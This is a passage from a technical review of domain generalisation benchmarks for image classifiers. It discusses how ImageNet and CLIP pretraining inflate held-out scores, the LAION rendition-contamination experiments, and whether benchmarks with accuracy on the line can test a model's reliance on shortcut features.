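| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing won by 3 to 4 points on the three domains closest to ImageNet and lost by 31 points on the one furthest away. Across Office-Home it led by about 2.4 points, which is more than CORAL's lead over ERM there in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues conclude that on many test domains most of the accuracy comes from the pretrained weights. They regard this as leakage, because ImageNet's images and class labels both resemble the test data. A method could then rise in the rankings by preserving the ImageNet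 features better, without learning more from the training domains.

"Leakage" may be too strong a word. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning can damage good features, and linear probing avoids that damage. When linear probing does well on a test domain, it shows that the ImageNet features suit that domain, but they can suit it even if ImageNet contains few similar images.

Yu and colleagues advise comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or on *self-supervised* weights, which a network learns from images without labels. Of the datasets they used, only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for training from scratch. On Office-Home, switching a ResNet-50 to self-supervised weights lowered the accuracy of linear probing from 67.9 to 43.4 per cent and that of fine-tuning from 65.5 to 57.3. Linear probing no longer did better than fine-tuning, which they take as a sign of less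 leakage. But weaker features would have the same effect, and the self-supervised network was still trained on ImageNet's photos.

Their leaderboards of ten methods give this advice some further support. The ranking from scratch correlated at 0.26 with the ranking using supervised ImageNet weights, and at 0.58 and 0.60 with the two rankings using self-supervised weights. With only ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

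### Scores with CLIP in 2026

ImageNet's training set has 1.3 million images, mostly photographs. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is known as *zero-shot* classification. To tell dogs from horses, CLIP compares an image's embedding with those of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse" and picks the closer one.

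Gan and Wei (2026), in *SHED*, report zero-shot CLIP alongside CLIP fine-tuned with ERM and with their own method, SHED, which subtracts each domain's average embedding so that the style of the images matters less. DomainBed's ERM scores, from an ImageNet backbone, are added for comparison:

| Dataset | ERM, ImageNet weights | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with ERM | CLIP with SHED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
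| PACS | 85.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 87.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 33.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 |

On PACS, CLIP scored almost 11 points above DomainBed's ERM without training on any PACS images. Fine-tuning it on three of the four styles did not change its accuracy on the fourth. On Terra Incognita, by contrast, zero-shot CLIP did worse than DomainBed's ERM, and fine-tuning on other camera locations raised its accuracy by 27.5 points.

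*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports still higher scores of 98.5 per cent on PACS, 93.2 on Office-Home and 75.8 on DomainNet for a method guided by CLIP's text embeddings. Its score for zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet is 49.7 per cent, almost 8 points lower than Gan and Wei's, although the two papers' zero-shot scores on PACS and Office-Home are nearly the same. A method's apparent gain on DomainNet therefore depends partly on which paper's baseline it is compared with.

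Specialised methods are no longer needed for a score like this on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with plain ERM on frozen CLIP features scored 98.6 per cent with a large model and 95.0 per cent with the smallest one tested. With DINOv2, a family of image models trained without captions, the same method scored 87.6 per cent with the small model and 96.1 per cent with the large one. ERM scored only 62.2 per cent on the frozen backbone used in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*.

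PACS now leaves little room to compare methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) discarded 3 per cent of PACS images because they fell in a range where too many labels were wrong. SHED's error on PACS is 2.4 per cent, so wrong labels could account for a good part of it. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) also notes that existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

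Not everyone has moved to CLIP. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still lists DomainBed's original PACS scores for comparison. Two papers from the same year can therefore report PACS scores ten points apart because of their pretrained models rather than their methods.

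A comparison within one type of network suggests that CLIP's advantage is not just a matter of size. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) presents a method, DoP, that uses CLIP's version of ResNet-50 and no training images from the benchmark. The paper also lists SAGM, which fine-tunes an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the training domains:

| Dataset | SAGM, ImageNet weights, trained on the benchmark | DoP, CLIP weights, no benchmark images | Difference |
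|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.6 | 93.7 | +7.1 |
| Office-Home | 70.1 | 74.7 | +4.6 |
| DomainNet | 45.0 | 50.7 | +5.7 |
| VLCS | 80.0 | 80.3 | +0.3 |

VLCS is the only one of the four that consists entirely of photographs, and CLIP has almost no advantage there. We would expect this if CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on them. But CLIP also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and on captions instead of class labels, and these differences could also have helped.

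### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated these explanations by training CLIP models from scratch on photographs alone. They distinguish *sample contamination*, where the pretraining data contain copies or near copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, where the data contain other images in the same style, such as sketches of different objects. Earlier work had removed near copies from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or similar, so the earlier work had not tested for domain contamination.

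They call such images *renditions*, and built two datasets from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images:

1. Remove near duplicates, which leaves about 200 million images.
2. Label 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image with fine, realistic texture counts as natural and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. Collages and images that consist mainly of text are ambiguous.
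3. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to recognise natural images and renditions, and use the rest to choose and test them.
4. Set each classifier's threshold so strictly that 98 per cent of the images it accepts from the validation set are correct, then run it on all 200 million.

This produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. Most of the collection went into neither dataset, because the thresholds exclude any doubtful image. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, since in several DomainNet domains at least 5 per cent of the images were of the wrong type, either natural images in a rendition domain or renditions in a natural one.

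Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same CLIP network on several datasets of 57 million images each. The scores are zero-shot accuracies on the cleaned test sets, averaged over five sets of natural images and seven of renditions, including five of DomainNet's six domains:

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
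| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random images from the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The only difference between the first two rows is that renditions replace 13 million of the natural images. The number of images and the training procedure are the same, so a lack of data or captions can't explain the fall.

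A small share of renditions in the training data seems to be enough. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that only 8 to 14 per cent of the random images were renditions, with many more that were ambiguous, yet the network trained on them did about as well on renditions as on photographs.

This result may not carry over fully to the published CLIP, because the networks in this experiment are much weaker, with around 40 per cent accuracy, and were trained on a seventh as many images. However, the ratio between accuracy on renditions with and without contaminated data stayed near 0.4 for most test sets as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the same at larger scales, which is reasonable but untested.

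Mayilvahanan and colleagues' claim that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation goes a little too far, because photographs do teach a network something that carries over to drawings. The network trained on photographs got 17.8 per cent right, while guessing would get well under 1 per cent on some of the test sets, which have hundreds of classes. A few renditions may have slipped past the classifier into its training set, but probably not enough to explain all of that accuracy. The researchers also found that a network with more photographs in its training set needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

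The experiment also differs from leave-one-domain-out evaluation because it uses a single broad training domain and no fine-tuning. A DomainBed model with sketches held out is still fine-tuned on paintings and cartoons. Fine-tuning the photograph-only network in the same way might make the fall on PACS smaller.

### Splitting test images by how well CLIP already knew them

Teterwak and colleagues first tested whether a fine-tuned model does better on test images that have a close match in the pretraining data. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M and compared that similarity with the model's accuracy. The two were related, but not strongly.

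They propose the *alignment hypothesis* instead, which holds that what matters is how well pretraining connected an image to its correct label. The alignment score of an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$a(x,y)=\frac{\langle f_I(x),f_T(y)\rangle}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(y)\|}$$

where $f_I(x)$ is the image's embedding before any fine-tuning and $f_T(y)$ is the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a dog". This is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a higher score means a closer match. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose steeply with the score, from almost zero at the bottom to nearly perfect at the top.

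Teterwak and colleagues used this score to divide the test images of five DomainBed datasets:

- They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels. This removed 12.4 per cent of VLCS, 7.6 per cent of DomainNet and smaller shares of the others.
- Images from 0.15 to 0.21 form the *out-of-pretraining* part.
- Images from 0.21 to 0.4 form the *in-pretraining* part.
- They discarded images above 0.4, which often had the name of the object written in them.

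They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to climb there, and concede that the choice is somewhat subjective. All methods trained on the original datasets, with each domain held out in turn, and only the test images were divided. The upper bound in the last row comes from a model that also trained on 80 per cent of the test domain:

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Whole test domain |
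|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that methods have nearly solved the in-pretraining part but all do poorly on the rest.

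CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on the out-of-pretraining part, but the model trained on the test domain also lost 15.2 points. More than half of CLIPood's drop may therefore come from images that are harder or still mislabelled. A fairer measure is CLIPood's shortfall against that model, which was 6.3 points on the in-pretraining part and 18.7 on the out-of-pretraining part. Most of both shortfalls comes from Terra Incognita; on the other four datasets, they averaged 0.4 and 7.6 points respectively. The effect of weak alignment is still clear, but much smaller than the raw drop in accuracy suggests.

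(The paper's text has the best method beating the upper bound on three datasets in the in-pretraining part. In its table this happens only on PACS and Office-Home. On DomainNet the best method scored 78.9 per cent and the upper bound 81.6.)

The names of the two parts are also misleading, because an image can score low even if the pretraining data included it or others in its style. CLIP may have trained on many such images and learned them badly, or the label may be poorly worded. Zero-shot CLIP classifies by the same cosine, so the low-scoring images are largely those it was likely to get wrong before fine-tuning. The split is therefore useful for measuring how well fine-tuning corrects the pretrained model's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well a model performs on a domain it has never trained on.

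The specialised methods did better than the paper's pessimistic tone implies. CLIPood beat ERM by 13.6 points on the in-pretraining part and by 10.1 on the out-of-pretraining part. The large gain on the second part, whose images CLIP had learned poorly, suggests that these methods do more than preserve what CLIP already knew.

### A harder test for pretrained models

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for CLIP. They compared pairs of domains using a network that estimates how far an image is from its training data, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together. Domains that are supposed to differ from each other are therefore poorly separated. Some clustering is expected, though, because all the domains in a benchmark show the same kinds of object.

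Their alternative is to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 other datasets, each scored by how far out of distribution it is. The score is the average of an image distance and a class-name distance. It had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, so CLIP tended to do worse on more distant datasets. On the most distant ones, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

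However, the image distance alone had a correlation of only −0.10, while the class-name distance had −0.61. The test mostly measures the effect of changing the classes, which is largely why it is harder than DomainBed, where the classes stay fixed and only the domain changes.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a domain, since retraining it without one would cost too much. They trained it further on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities. At the same time, they trained its image encoder to make DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from random noise. A control model had only the captioned images:

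| Zero-shot accuracy | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, real photos | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of the 33 test datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by about 9 points on DomainNet's six domains and by 4 on the 33 datasets that CLIP was not meant to forget. The model still recognised 45.5 per cent of the sketches. It is somewhat less accurate overall and retains much of what it learned about drawings, so it is a poor substitute for a model that never trained on them.

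After the forgetting step, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet. MIRO raised accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8 to 74.1 per cent but lowered it from 52.7 to 33.2 per cent on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 69.8 per cent on ImageNet and kept 52.6 per cent on ImageNet-R. Son and colleagues take results like this as evidence that methods which rely on pretrained weights struggle once the relevant knowledge is gone. But MIRO also replaced CLIP's text-based classifier with a new linear one, which could have caused part of the drop on ImageNet-R.

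### Broad pretraining as a route to robustness

There is a good case for allowing this kind of pretraining. Domain generalisation assumes that users have no data from the test domain, but anyone can download a model trained on web images, and someone who needs to classify sketches will not mind that it has trained on other sketches. Yu and colleagues want weaker weights for comparing methods, but they agree that anyone who only wants the best test performance should use the strongest weights available. The LAION experiments also support this approach, since replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The gain on renditions was far larger than the improvement any method in DomainBed achieved over ERM.

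The argument works as long as the web covers the domain that the user will face. Benchmark designers hold out sketches to represent any new domain, such as slides from a fourth hospital. If a model has trained on millions of drawings, 97 per cent accuracy on held-out sketches is good evidence that it can classify sketches but very weak evidence that it can classify the slides. Yu and colleagues mention medicine as a field where privacy and cost make it hard to collect enough varied data, so pretraining is least likely to cover the new domain in a field where shifts between sites are common.

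Pretraining seems to help less on Terra Incognita than on PACS. In experiments by Teterwak and colleagues, CLIPood scored 58.5 per cent on Terra Incognita's held-out camera locations, while a model that had also trained on photos from those locations scored 92.4. On PACS, the same two models scored 96.8 and 97.2. CLIP has surely trained on many pictures of animals, but few web photos look like those a camera trap takes at night.

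With a pretrained backbone, a held-out score depends on the pretraining data, the network and the fine-tuning method. To isolate the method's contribution, researchers need to compare it with zero-shot classification and ERM, both from the same pretrained weights. In Gan and Wei's results on PACS, CLIP scored 96.2 before any fine-tuning and 97.6 after fine-tuning with SHED. On Terra Incognita, it scored 33.4 before fine-tuning, 60.9 with ERM and 62.5 with SHED, so ERM added 27.5 points and SHED only 1.6 more.

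The ERM baseline also needs to be strong. ERM starting from CLIP-type weights scored 96.1 per cent on PACS in Gan and Wei's experiments but only 85.2 per cent in those of Teterwak and colleagues. One likely reason is that Gan and Wei kept CLIP's text encoder as the classifier, so fine-tuning started from a model that could already do the task. SHED's gain on PACS would have been 12.4 points over the weaker baseline, instead of 1.5 over the stronger one.

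## Splits that do not penalise shortcuts

A held-out domain can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Suppose the bluer stain that marks tumour slides at one of the three training hospitals also marks them at the fourth. A classifier that relies on the stain will then do well at the fourth hospital, and its score will look like good generalisation. Some researchers think most popular benchmarks have this flaw. Their main evidence is *accuracy on the line*, the pattern in which OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy across models.

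### Three thousand models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran the same experiment on many pairs of ID and OOD data:

1. Train a large number of models on the ID data, varying the type of model, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimiser.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and an OOD test set.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

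They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. Before fitting a line, they applied the *probit transform* $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The transform turns 50 per cent into 0, 84.1 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, where a trend in raw accuracy would have to bend to stay below 100 per cent.

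The fits were remarkably close. In these results, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| ID data | OOD data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
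| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, 2002 to 2013 | FMoW, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding more training data moved a model along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but rarely off it. Miller and colleagues found the same on several other shifts, including FMoW.

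Miller and colleagues write that improving ID performance reliably improves OOD performance on the shifts with a linear trend, but that nobody knows whether this is the only way or the best way to improve OOD performance. Their finding therefore does not justify concentrating on ID accuracy and ignoring methods designed for new domains.

### Why a line appears, and when it doesn't

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such lines. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with its centre at $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the OOD data, the centre moves to $(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)y$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier that does not depend on $\Delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

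$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Their simulation uses $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, so a classifier with 97.7 per cent ID accuracy should reach about 91.9 per cent on OOD data, and one with 84.1 per cent should reach about 75.8 per cent.

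The theorem relies on $\Delta$ having a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction that a classifier uses. It also assumes that the class signal shrinks by the same factor $\alpha$ everywhere. So the theorem covers shifts that weaken all the useful features equally, but not a shift that reverses one feature and leaves the rest unchanged. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses $\Delta$. A shortcut that reverses would have a similar effect without an adversary.

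Some real shifts show no clear linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with about 95 per cent ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent at the test hospital, and scores still varied widely after averaging over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

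Miller and colleagues found a clearer exception with artificial noise. When they added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test photos, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photos, so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This agrees with their theory, which predicts a line only when the ID and OOD data have the same covariance up to a constant factor.

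Pretraining can also change the line. On FMoW, fine-tuned ImageNet models lay on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they lay on a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may help a network cope with new camera angles. This would help with camera traps but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

### A core feature and a shortcut

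A small invented example shows how a shortcut can produce either a rising or a falling line. Suppose a core feature, such as the shape of a digit, gives the right label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. A shortcut gives the right label 85 per cent of the time in the training domains, and with probability $p$ in the held-out domain. Each model follows the shortcut on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the inputs and the core feature on the rest. Its accuracies are

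$$A_{\text{ID}}=0.75(1-q)+0.85q=0.75+0.10q$$

$$A_{\text{OOD}}=0.75(1-q)+pq=0.75+(p-0.75)q$$

Both are linear in $q$, so models that differ only in $q$ lie exactly on a line, with slope

$$\frac{p-0.75}{0.10}$$

| Shortcut's accuracy in the held-out domain | OOD accuracy, $q=0$ | OOD accuracy, $q=0.5$ | OOD accuracy, $q=1$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 77.5 | 80 | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
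| 70% | 75 | 72.5 | 70 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 75 | 42.5 | 10 | −6.5 |

ID accuracy rises from 75 to 80 to 85 per cent across the three values of $q$. At $p=0.80$, the model that relies completely on the shortcut does best on the held-out domain, so a method that removed the shortcut would rank lower. At $p=0.10$, the same model gets nine out of ten examples wrong, so that split reveals its reliance on the shortcut.

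In this example, relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy when $p$ is below 0.75, even if its correlation with the label does not reverse. At $p=0.70$, the shortcut still predicts the label quite well, but less well than the core feature.

Ranking models by their drop from ID to OOD accuracy, instead of by OOD accuracy itself, can reverse the order. At $p=0.80$ the model that uses only the shortcut drops from 85 to 80 per cent, while the model that uses only the core feature stays at 75, so a researcher who compared drops would prefer the core model despite its lower OOD accuracy. Published rankings almost always use OOD accuracy.

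### Coloured MNIST tests for the shortcut once

In Coloured MNIST, where the colour of a digit is a planted shortcut, the case of $p=0.10$ is the test on the −90% domain. The other two tests in DomainBed's rotation are quite different. The same arithmetic, with training domains of equal size, gives:

| Test domain | Colour right in training | Colour right in test | Slope | ERM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
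| −90% | 85% | 10% | −6.5 | 10.0 |
| +80% | 50% | 80% | −0.2 | 72.9 |
| +90% | 45% | 90% | −0.5 | 71.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained these scores with training-domain validation. When +80% or +90% is the test domain, ERM learns shape instead of colour, so these two scores only show that it can recognise digits. Only the score of 10.0 is evidence about reliance on a shortcut, and it has a third of the weight in DomainBed's average.

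Both of the other slopes are negative because a model that followed colour in those splits would lose ID accuracy and gain OOD accuracy. Colour happens to predict the label well in the test domain. A negative slope therefore doesn't guarantee that a split penalises the shortcut.

Whether ERM relies on colour depends on which fourth domain is added. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that with an added +70% domain, the baseline methods still did far worse on their worst domain than on a typical one. With a −80% domain instead, the gap was much smaller. The paper's explanation is that the colour rule in the −80% domain carries over to −90%. A simpler explanation is that the added domain changes how well colour predicts the label in the pooled training data. When −90% is the test domain, colour is right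 80 per cent of the time across +90%, +80% and +70%, which is more often than shape, but only 63 per cent of the time if −80% replaces +70%, which is less often than shape.

### The charge of misspecification

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are closer to the case of $p=0.80$ than to that of $p=0.10$. They start by observing that ERM, which uses any feature that predicts the label, often has the highest OOD accuracy, and that gains in ID accuracy generally raise OOD accuracy. Both observations seem to conflict with the usual account of shortcuts, because if shortcuts did harm on these benchmarks, the models that exploit them most should lose accuracy on the held-out domain.

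They attribute this to *misspecified* splits, on which relying on a shortcut does not lower the OOD score, either because the shift leaves the shortcut useful or because there was no shortcut to begin with. A well-specified split contains a shift that makes the shortcut harmful.

They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* makes a closely related argument and states one such condition in words, which is that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse in the OOD data or its signal must become sufficiently weak compared with its noise.

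A two-feature version of the Gaussian model makes "sufficiently" concrete. Let the core feature have mean $y$ and variance 1 in every domain. Let the shortcut have mean $y$ and variance 1 in training, but mean $my$ and variance $\tau^2$ in the held-out domain, and let the two features be independent within each class. The best linear classifier for the training data adds the two features together, which makes it right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for the core feature alone. In the held-out domain, its accuracy is

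$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

while the core feature alone still gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 per cent. As long as the shortcut has not reversed, using it does harm if

$$\tau^2>m^2+2m$$

With the noise unchanged ($\tau=1$), the shortcut does harm only if its signal falls below about 41 per cent of its training strength. With the signal unchanged ($m=1$), it does harm only if the noise variance more than triples. If the shortcut reverses, so that $m$ is negative, it does harm at any level of noise. A mild change, such as $m=0.8$, leaves the combined classifier at 89.8 per cent accuracy, and the split still rewards the shortcut.

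### The audit, split by split

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how a shortcut relates to the label.

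Two other papers examine individual splits. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset. Their main aim was to find groups of held-out examples on which the correlation turns negative, but they also report results on the full splits. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) classify benchmarks by the pattern the models form.

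| Training data → held-out data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, early → late years | positive, $R^2$ 0.98 | Miller and colleagues |
| iWildCam, old → new cameras | positive, $R^2$ 0.88 with pretraining | Miller and colleagues |
| Terra Incognita, three locations → the fourth (L46) | positive, correlation 0.89 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| PACS, three styles → sketches | positive | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
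| PACS, sketches → photos | no clear trend | Teney and colleagues |
| VLCS, three collections → LabelMe | positive | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| CivilComments | positive | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| DomainNet, infographics → quick drawings | OOD accuracy low for all models | Teney and colleagues |
| Camelyon17, three hospitals → another | no clear trend | Miller and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | negative | Teney and colleagues |
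| Camelyon17 | positive | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |

Papers have reached three different verdicts on whether Camelyon17 shows accuracy on the line. This is probably partly because they used different collections of models, but they also have different standards for what counts as a line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.09, so the line may account for less than a tenth of the variation. Even the correlation of 0.89 on Terra Incognita corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.79, well below the 0.98 on FMoW. "Accuracy on the line" can therefore mean that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly or only weakly.

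The two PACS rows also differ, and Coloured MNIST has one test that penalises relying on colour and two that don't. DomainBed turns each dataset into three, four or six different splits, so misspecification should be judged for each split rather than for the whole dataset.

(The vocabulary is confusing here. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for the situation that produces a negative correlation, which is nearly the opposite of how Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues use "misspecified". The second meaning applies throughout.)

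### A rising line can hide a harmful shortcut

If every well-specified split lacks a line, then a split with a line must be misspecified. The logic is valid, but it needs the line to hold for all models. As Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state the definition, there must be a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every model }f$$

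An audit can only check existing models. If these all rely on the shortcut to a similar extent, their accuracy on the held-out domain can rise almost linearly with their accuracy on the training domains, even on a split where the shortcut severely reduces held-out accuracy.

Suppose two models in the toy example both follow the shortcut on half the inputs, but one reads the core feature correctly 65 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. On the split with $p=0.10$, their ID accuracies are 75 and 80 per cent, and their OOD accuracies are 37.5 and 42.5 per cent. The better model is 5 points ahead on both, so the slope is +1. A researcher who plotted only models like these would see accuracy on the line, and would not find out that a model without the shortcut scores 75 per cent on the held-out domain.

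More generally, let core accuracy $c$ and reliance $q$ vary independently between models, with means $\bar c$ and $\bar q$ and variances $v_c$ and $v_q$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{ID}},A_{\text{OOD}})=\big[(1-\bar q)^2+v_q\big]v_c+(0.85-\bar c)(p-\bar c)\,v_q$$

The first term comes from differences in skill and is never negative. The second comes from differences in reliance on the shortcut, and is negative when the shortcut helps in training and hurts in the held-out domain. With $\bar c=0.75$, $\bar q=0.5$, $p=0.10$ and a standard deviation of 0.2 in $q$, the correlation is positive when the standard deviation of core accuracy exceeds about 9.5 points. A mixture of weak and strong networks could easily vary by that much.

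Teney and colleagues make a related criticism of the earlier experiments. They are surprised that positive correlations are so common, since the opposite pattern is also possible, and they found other patterns on some real datasets when they used more diverse models. Training thousands of networks does not help much if they all come from ordinary ERM with different settings, because some of them need to not use the features that ERM usually learns.

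Alternatively, a dataset may contain no harmful shortcut. Several features might predict the label equally well in every domain, while the shift makes all of them harder to read. The line would then slope upward, and removing any of the features would be a mistake. Stanford HAI describes misspecified benchmarks in roughly this way, as an ideal setting in which the training data contain no associations that could do harm later. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also accept that without shortcuts, there may be no group of held-out examples with a negative correlation.

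"Misspecified" is an unfortunate word for such a split because it suggests that someone built the benchmark badly, and the split may be a good sample of what the model will meet. If in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy have a positive linear relationship across a diverse set of models, I would read that as good evidence that the split can't test for shortcuts, but as very little evidence about whether the training data contain any.

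### Other ways to break a line

The absence of a line is just as hard to interpret. According to Stanford HAI's summary, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line. But adding independent noise to each pixel broke the line for CIFAR-10, even though nobody had planted a shortcut there.

Camelyon17 may be another example. Miller and colleagues suspected that its scores vary so much because many patches come from the same few slides and look alike. They tested this by making several altered copies of a small set of CIFAR-10 photos. OOD accuracy varied much more when the near copies filled the test set than when they filled the training set. Camelyon17 may therefore lack a clear linear trend between in-distribution and OOD accuracy partly because its test hospital has only ten slides.

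Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can even turn the correlation negative when combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. To fit a wrongly labelled training example, a model has to use something other than the true signal, and it can use nuisance features. This may do little damage on ID data but a lot once a shift changes those features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect by crowding out the more complex true signal, so label noise and shortcuts are not always separate explanations.

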